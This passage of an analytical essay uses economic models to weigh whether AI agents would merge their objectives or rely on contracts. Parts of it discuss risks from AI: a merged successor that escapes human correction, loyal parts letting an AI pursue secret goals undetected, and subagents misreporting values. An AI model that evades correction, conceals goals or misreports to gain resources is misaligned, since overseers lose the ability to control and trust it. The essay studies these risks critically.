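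Suppose an event the contract doesn't cover occurs with probability q, and B can then demand half of the return. Otherwise A, having paid its fee in advance, keeps the whole return. A expects to keep a share of 1 − q/2, so it invests until 2x equals 8(1 − q/2), which gives x = 4 − 2q. The surplus falls short of 16 by (4 − x)², or 4q². If an uncovered event also leads to haggling that uses up 3, as in the earlier example, the expected loss from haggling is 3q.

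| Chance of an uncovered event | A invests | Loss from underinvestment | Expected cost of haggling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

A contract that covers nine cases in ten removes 99 percent of the loss from underinvestment, because A gives up only the last and least valuable part of its investment. Most of the remaining loss comes from haggling, which AIs might do quickly. If A and B repeat the project every year and merging costs 20 more than writing a contract, the merger recovers that extra cost in 8 years if half of all cases fall outside the contract, and in about 59 years if one in ten does.

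The comparison also makes the merger look better than it is by assuming that the merged objective has no gaps. The language models that reversed a choice when someone reworded it had no settled preference about it, and a successor built from such preferences would meet unforeseen cases where its objective doesn't clearly rank the options. Nobody inside the successor would exploit the gap, as the mine's owner could, but the successor might choose badly or in a way that one of the original AIs would never have accepted.

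A and B could also write a contract that falls back on a shared objective. Their programs would follow the agreed terms where those apply. In any other case, the programs would take the action with the highest total return and divide that return in fixed proportions. A and B would act as a merged agent on that one project, but each would still pursue its own goal elsewhere. Each would therefore have reason to misstate its costs or shift outside costs into the project, so the programs would need reliable measurements of both agents' costs.

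Contracts are better than merging when the two AIs can foresee most of what will happen, when the project is a small part of what they own, when one side is too weak to check a whole new mind, or when nobody can extract the AIs' values. Merging becomes more attractive when both can inspect the successor about equally well, and when the relationship is long and covers nearly everything they do, so that contracts would keep leaving gaps. Neither remedy is available if the AIs can't verify even a simple program.

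The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will grow gradually. He thinks power would concentrate in groups of closely cooperating AIs slowly enough for people to notice and respond. He expects humans to hand over control while AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do and still need laws, compromise and trade among themselves. One reply is that gradual growth doesn't stop AIs from eventually acting as a single agent. Barnett's argument concerns the period before that, and it could still fail if the ability jumped once someone learned to verify a mind.

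If he is right about the pace, AIs will probably be able to verify limited promises well before they can verify a successor, so they would already be trading under enforceable contracts by the time a merger became possible. In the worked example, a merger raises the surplus from 12 to 16 when there are no enforceable contracts, but adds only 0.34 when a contract covers nine cases in ten.

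## Whether merged agents bear the costs of integrated firms

A merger also has running costs. Companies stop growing partly because each supplier they buy adds internal costs. Dai originally argued that merged AIs would avoid one of the largest of these, agency costs. He is mostly right about costs that arise because people in a firm want different things. But a merged agent still has to move information between its parts, and merging carries some risks that companies hardly face.

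### Incentives and interference

An acquired manager gets a smaller share of the result and so invests less, as B did in the example with two investors. A part of a fully merged agent has no income of its own to lose, so it invests the ideal amount no matter who controls the machines.

Acquired managers may also work to protect their positions. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model a manager who can entrench herself to make the company less likely to sell her division. Whether this works depends on how specialized the division's assets are. Larger gains from combining two businesses can worsen her incentives, so the merger with the largest potential gains isn't always the best one. A part of a merged agent that shares the agent's objective would accept its own closure if that served the objective better.

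Neither cost would limit the size of firms if owners could leave good managers alone. Williamson (1985) devoted a chapter of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* to why they can't. He asked why a large firm can't do everything a collection of small firms can, and more. The large firm would let each unit run as it did when it was independent, and step in only where it expected a net gain. Peter Klein (2006), who is not the Klein of the Fisher Body debate, explains in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* that each project would then be at least as profitable as it was alone, so one firm could take on an almost unlimited number. Williamson called this policy selective intervention and considered it a fiction, as Foss (2006) recounts in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*

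The owner can't make the promise believable. Suppose a printer sells his press to a publisher and stays on to run it, and the publisher promises him the whole return. If he trusts the promise, then with the costs and returns of the one-investor example, he invests 4 and the surplus is 16. But the publisher now controls the press and its accounts, and can find grounds to take the return, for instance by charging the press for a share of head office costs. If the printer expects this to happen one time in four, he counts on 6 per unit instead of 8 and invests 3, and the surplus falls to 15. The purchase is then worthwhile only if the publisher's useful interventions bring in more than 1.

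The center of a merged agent doesn't need to make such a promise. It gains nothing by taking a return from one of its parts, because both would use the money for the same ends. It intervenes when it expects the total to rise, and a part with the same information would have asked it to. In *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss describes authority as hard to use in a fine-grained way without undermining incentives, autonomy or information. In a full merger, only the loss of information still matters. The center may think an order will bring in 3 when it will cost 5. The part can correct the center and has no reason to distort the figures, but it may not know that the center is mistaken.

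Robin Hanson turned Williamson's question into a comparison in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*. He compares a dozen separate companies, each with its own chief executive, published accounts and investors, with the same dozen run as divisions of one company. The divisions keep the same accounts and bonuses as far as possible, and shares track each division. A chief at the top "looks for rare chances to gain value" by coordinating them and otherwise leaves them alone. Hanson thinks profitability data show that the largest firms are usually too big, and asks why they need to split up when they could run themselves this way.

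Hanson thinks chiefs are more likely to be unwilling than unable to leave their divisions mostly alone. A chief who does so has little to do and should perhaps earn less than the people running the divisions. That gives chiefs a reason to interfere more than is good for the company. If Hanson is right, the obstacle is the chief's interest in pay and status, which the center of a merged agent wouldn't have.

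### Internal lobbying

Another answer to Hanson's puzzle doesn't depend on the chief being selfish. A chief who can move money between divisions is worth lobbying. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity*, call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the effort people spend trying to sway decisions for their own benefit, the bad decisions that follow when they succeed, and whatever the organization does to limit such lobbying.

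Milgrom and Roberts think the main cost of using markets is bargaining over short-term arrangements. Bringing two businesses under one authority saves some of that bargaining but creates an authority that managers can lobby. Under the same contest formula that described AIs building up strength before a merger, two managers competing for a budget worth 10 to either of them would each spend 2.5 on lobbying. If the budget would do equally well in either division, the company loses 5 without using the budget any better. If the chief rarely finds chances to coordinate the divisions, the gains from coordination may not cover that loss.

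Nobody lobbies inside a fully merged agent, because no part has a private benefit to seek. A large agent will probably delegate, though, and its subagents might care too much about their own tasks. Suppose the merged agent can fund one of two projects. Each is worth 10 or 6, with even odds, and only the subagent in charge of it knows which. The merged agent funds the project with the higher reported value and tosses a coin if the reports match. If the reports are honest, it gets 9 on average. If both subagents always claim 10, it always tosses a coin and averages 8.

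Suppose each subagent gives the other's project a fraction k of the weight it gives its own. Consider a subagent whose project is worth 6, and suppose the other subagent reports honestly. If the first subagent is also honest, half the time the other project is worth 10 and gets the money, which the first subagent values at 10k. The other half of the time, a coin toss decides between two projects worth 6, which it values at 3 + 3k. The average value to it is 1.5 + 6.5k. If it claims 10 instead, half the time it faces a coin toss against a project that really is worth 10, which it values at 3 + 5k, and half the time it wins outright and gets 6. The average is then 4.5 + 2.5k.

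A subagent therefore gains by lying if k is below 0.75, and the threshold is the same if the other subagent always claims 10. Slightly biased subagents would do no harm here. But a merged agent that doesn't know how biased its subagents are has to audit them or discount what they tell it, and both are influence costs too.

It is uncertain whether subagents will be biased. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI's modules "need not have individual preferences" that diverge from those of the whole, but he was claiming only that this is possible. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, expects that copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI) could specialize and probably keep the same values. By contrast, he argues, an organization that used digital copies of human brains and gave each task to the brain that does it best would be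 full of people who want different things.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the post with Dai, pointed out that the argument fails for a collection of AI services that developers optimize separately for particular tasks. Dai agreed that such services would probably have conflicts of interest. A merged agent that buys specialist AIs, or trains its own narrowly, could therefore have a milder version of a company's internal politics.

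### Parts that see different facts

Two parts of an agent can also fail to cooperate when both want the same thing. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, analyzes teams, which they define as groups whose members share one goal but have different information. A team has no conflicts of interest, so its losses come from limits on what each member knows and can tell the others.

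Suppose a merged agent runs both the coal mine and the power plant. Each morning the mine digs low-ash or high-ash coal, and the plant sets its boilers for one or the other. If the coal and the boiler setting match, the agent gains 10. It gains another 4 if the mine digs the coal that is easier to reach that day, and another 4 if the setting suits the boilers' condition. The part of the agent at the mine sees only which coal is easier to reach, and the part at the plant sees only which setting suits the boilers. These two facts are independent, and each is equally likely to favor either type of coal.

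| What the parts do | Chance that they match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows what it sees | 50% | 13 |
| Both always choose low-ash | 100% | 14 |
| The mine follows what it sees and tells the plant | 100% | 16 |

In the first row, neither the mine nor the plant can improve the result by switching rules alone, although both would be better off if they switched together. If the mine alone switched to always digging low-ash coal, it would still match the plant half the time, but it would more often dig the coal that is harder to reach, and the average would fall to 11. The average would also fall if only the plant switched. Two AIs that design a successor jointly can avoid this problem by writing the better rule into it.

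Even with a shared objective, getting from 14 to 16 takes a message every morning, and no rule does better than 16. If the message costs more than 2 or can't arrive in time, the merged agent should settle for 14.

Hanson has said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He said that many other factors affect coordination but did not list them, and he found the idea that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating than people implausible on its face. Dai replied that most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values, and asked what the other factors were. He got no answer and could not find anywhere that Hanson had written them down. He later gave Hanson's remark as his main reason for remaining unsure. One commenter suggested that agents also need common knowledge that their values match and that each is willing to cooperate.

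Team theory shows that Hanson's remark is correct, but not how much the other factors matter in practice. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* supports Hanson's view on that question. People who make doilies, for example, know that customers exist somewhere, but not how to find them. The post predicts that information problems will become more common as long-distance communication gets cheaper. Two AIs that are ready to merge have already found each other, so this particular difficulty matters less for them.

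Dai's side also has a good argument that differences in values make information problems worse. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* describes a model in which each of two managers knows only his own division's conditions and values its profits more than the other division's, which gives both managers a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose the mine's saving from digging the easier coal is equally likely to be 2 or 6 each day, while the plant's gain from the right setting is always 4. The best rule lets the mine choose the coal on days when its saving is 6 and the plant choose on the other days, for an average of 16.5. Inside a merged agent the mine reports its saving honestly, but a mine with its own profits to look after would claim 6 every day so that it always got to choose, and the average would fall back to 16.

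A merged agent loses more to dispersed knowledge when its parts communicate slowly. Dai argues that designers can search a much wider range of minds than evolution did, and will look for ones that coordinate well. This is a reason to expect AIs to become better at sharing information as well as goals. But a signal takes minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a part on Mars would often have to act on what it sees without waiting to hear from the rest of the agent.

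Language models also provide some evidence for Hanson. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite studies from 2025 in which systems of several cooperating models often did no better than a single good model, and sometimes did worse. Models working on one assigned task have little obvious reason to compete, so conflicting goals probably don't explain these failures. The failures may only show that those models were poor at working together.

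### One AGI running everything

Dai's June 2019 post makes a broader claim than his argument about mergers. Many industries have economies of scale, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing at a certain size. He argues that if a company's workers were all AGIs that wanted what its chief executive wants, almost all of its internal coordination costs would disappear, including monitoring, auditing, costly signaling and trades lost because one side can't trust what the other tells it. He sees no reason, on efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

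He illustrates the last kind of loss with a monopolist who doesn't know what each customer would pay. For example, if a product costs 2 to make, and one customer values it at 10 and another at 5, a price of 10 earns the seller 8, while a price of 5 sells two units and earns 6. So the seller charges 10, and the second customer goes without a product she values at 3 more than it costs to make. Asking her doesn't help, because she would understate her valuation, but copies of one AGI could learn each other's valuations by asking.

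Shah found the argument compelling for AGIs at about human level that do what their users intend, but thought it left out problems that have nothing to do with values. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Explaining the full plan to every worker might take a lot of effort even if all were perfectly loyal.

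Dai replied that if explaining the whole plan takes too much effort, each of Hanson's divisions can run as a separate company while the center makes only a few improvements, such as having divisions charge each other efficient prices. A larger organization would then never be less efficient than several smaller ones. This is selective intervention, and it works in Dai's case because loyal divisions don't have to worry about what the center will do to them.

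Shah then noticed that when divisions stop competing with other firms, the market no longer shows which of them do their jobs well. Dai thought separate accounts would reveal a division that was losing money. Shah had been imagining that each division would become the only supplier in its field, so the company would have no alternative even if it knew the division was inefficient. He wasn't sure of this and guessed that the effect was small. A merged agent could run two versions of a division against each other, but it would need the resources to run both.

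By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. The exchange is about copies of one AI, so unless the merger really leaves all the parts with one objective, it doesn't support Dai's claim that merged agents could grow very large.

### Economists on AI and the size of firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reach a similar conclusion with a model from the same family as Grossman and Hart's. Local managers and a headquarters invest in a business, and headquarters can own all the assets or leave them with the managers. Central ownership makes it possible to coordinate the assets, which multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. But it also takes away what the manager could earn alone, which is a fraction α of what the same effort would return in partnership with headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if

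λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could earn a fifth of the return alone, coordination has to raise returns by more than 60 percent.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never have the knowledge of people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this knowledge as an asset that managers can't hand over, in which case the managers should also own the equipment. They think AI weakens Hayek's argument by putting more of this knowledge into a form that headquarters can copy. The trend is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

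AI also lets headquarters handle more businesses. With ten managers, an α of one fifth and a headquarters that can handle only five of the ten businesses, the model guarantees that centralizing is better only if λ is above about 2.49. If headquarters can handle all ten, that threshold falls to about 1.24.

A merged agent would find centralizing easier still. The conditions include α because managers who own nothing invest less. Parts with a shared objective don't invest less, so any gain from coordination is enough to justify centralizing, and the center can leave whatever it can't process to the local parts without weakening their incentives.

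Two other works are less definite about mergers of firms but give reasons why AI might make firms larger. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, and that cheaper coordination might let it expand into many more industries. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs observe in *Transformative AI and Firms* (2025) that machines can pass on knowledge they can't explain, because copying a model's weights (the numbers set in training) also copies its knowledge. They leave open how this will affect the boundaries of firms.

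Other economists expect AI to favor markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, though they may also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI products for one field, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the complete product because assembling the components themselves cost more than the seller's markup. If an agent can assemble them cheaply, customers will pay only for the parts that are still hard to put together.

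The two predictions are compatible, because AI can make coordination cheaper both inside firms and between them. Suppose a task costs 5 to arrange with an outside supplier and 4 to manage internally. If AI halves both costs, the firm still does the task itself. If AI instead cuts the outside cost to 1 and the internal cost to 2, the firm uses the supplier.

Even research that favors markets treats hold-up as an exception. *The Headless Firm* (2026) expects firms to shrink as coordination between them gets cheaper and knowledge goes out of date faster, but it follows Williamson in arguing that highly specific investments still encourage integration. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a firm may outsource work and still need its own evidence and review to vouch for the result. All of this research concerns firms or agents that keep separate interests, so it is more relevant to whether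 AIs will contract or integrate than to whether they should merge their objectives.

### Risks of a permanent merger

Companies that regret a merger can often sell the acquired division, but two AIs that shut down in favor of a joint successor can't separate. Suppose a merger gains 4 a year if it goes well and loses 6 a year if it goes badly, with a 20 percent chance of going badly. Over ten years, two companies that find out after one year and can separate at no cost expect to gain 30.8, while the two AIs expect to gain 20, measured by their original goals. The companies should try a merger unless the chance of failure is above about 87 percent, but the AIs should refuse if it is above 40 percent.

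The AIs could store copies of themselves and have a device restart the copies if the merger went wrong. But whoever decided whether it had gone wrong could then hold up the merged agent, in the same way as makers who can restore an AI's old goal.

A flaw in the objective is also more dangerous after a merger. Suppose two AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of ruining everything they control because of such a flaw. The chance that both ruin their assets is 1 percent. If they merge and the successor has the same 10 percent chance, the expected loss is still a tenth of the assets, but losing everything is ten times as likely. The successor's chance may well be higher, since extracting and combining two sets of values gives the builders more opportunities for error.

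Employees who disagree with a bad plan partly protect the company from it, because they may object, work slowly or leave. A merged agent whose parts all share a flawed objective lacks this protection. Copying weights spreads knowledge easily, but it would also spread the flaw.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai raised the problem that an AI humans can correct may be unable to merge with one they can't. Companies have only a loose counterpart to this problem. Suppose A's makers can correct A, and nobody can correct B. If A's makers could also correct the successor, they could use B's former assets for any purpose they liked, so B would refuse to merge. If they couldn't, they would lose control of everything A had, so they would stop A from merging. The successor could accept corrections only with the consent of a representative of B's old goal, but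 that representative would be a separate claimant who could hold out for better terms.

A correctable AI loses little by this if it can write enforceable contracts that cover most cases. It can also gain from scale without merging, since Dai's economies-of-scale argument works for copies that all answer to one person and have no explicit utility functions. Such an arrangement would, however, give that person a great deal of power.

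### Outsiders

Customers usually lose when rivals merge. Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 2 to make. Competing sellers drive the price down to 2 and sell 8 units, and customers gain 32. A single merged seller charges 6 and sells 4 units. It makes a profit of 16, customers gain only 8, and the remaining 8 of the original 32 is lost.

A merger can also help customers if the two sellers make things that people use together. Suppose two monopolists each make half of a pair, at a cost of 1 per half, and the number of pairs customers buy is 10 minus the price of a pair. Separately, each charges about 3.67, because neither considers how its price reduces the other's sales, and the pair sells for about 7.33. Merged, they would charge 6 for the pair. Dai makes a related point about monopolies in different industries, which could supply each other at cost after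 merging.

The comparison with monopoly probably understates the danger to people outside a merger of powerful AIs. A monopolist needs customers, workers and laws that others enforce, but a merged agent that controlled most of the economy might need none of these. When two companies merge, the new company normally takes over their debts. A joint successor that no court could reach would keep A's promises to outsiders only if its objective or its need for their trust gave it a reason to.

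Agency costs also protect outsiders to some extent, because disloyal employees can reveal what a firm is doing. The loyalty that makes a merged agent efficient would weaken this protection. Bostrom noted that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees whom rivals could hire or bribe for information, so it could more easily pursue secret goals for a long time.

Shah and Dai disagreed about whether existing institutions could prevent such concentration. Shah thought they already stop companies from gaining too much power, and worried more about a government that its people could no longer control. Dai expected countries that put their economies under one AGI to outgrow those that refused. Shah replied that countries don't disappear when their economies fall behind, so competition might not select for centralization. Dai acknowledged that many Western intellectuals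 once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning against predicting the future from theory. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect more centralization, warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

| Cost | How it arises in firms | Whether it applies to a merged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened incentives | An acquired manager keeps less of the return on his effort | No, if every part shares the objective |
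| Selective intervention | The owner can't credibly promise to interfere only when it helps | No, though the center may interfere by mistake |
| Influence costs | Managers lobby whoever controls the budget | Only if subagents favor their own tasks strongly enough |
| Dispersed knowledge | Divisions see different facts, and communication is slow or biased | Yes, but the parts have no reason to lie |
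| Lost comparison with rivals | A division without competitors is hard to judge | Yes, but the effect is probably small |
| Irreversibility | Weak, because a company can often sell a division | Yes, if the original agents shut down |
| Error in the objective | Weaker, because employees may resist or leave | Yes, and it affects all the assets at once |
| Loss of correctability | Only a loose counterpart, such as a regulator's power to block a takeover | Yes, if the AIs answer to different people or only one can be corrected |
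| Harm to outsiders | Prices rise when rivals merge | Yes, and laws and informants may offer less protection |
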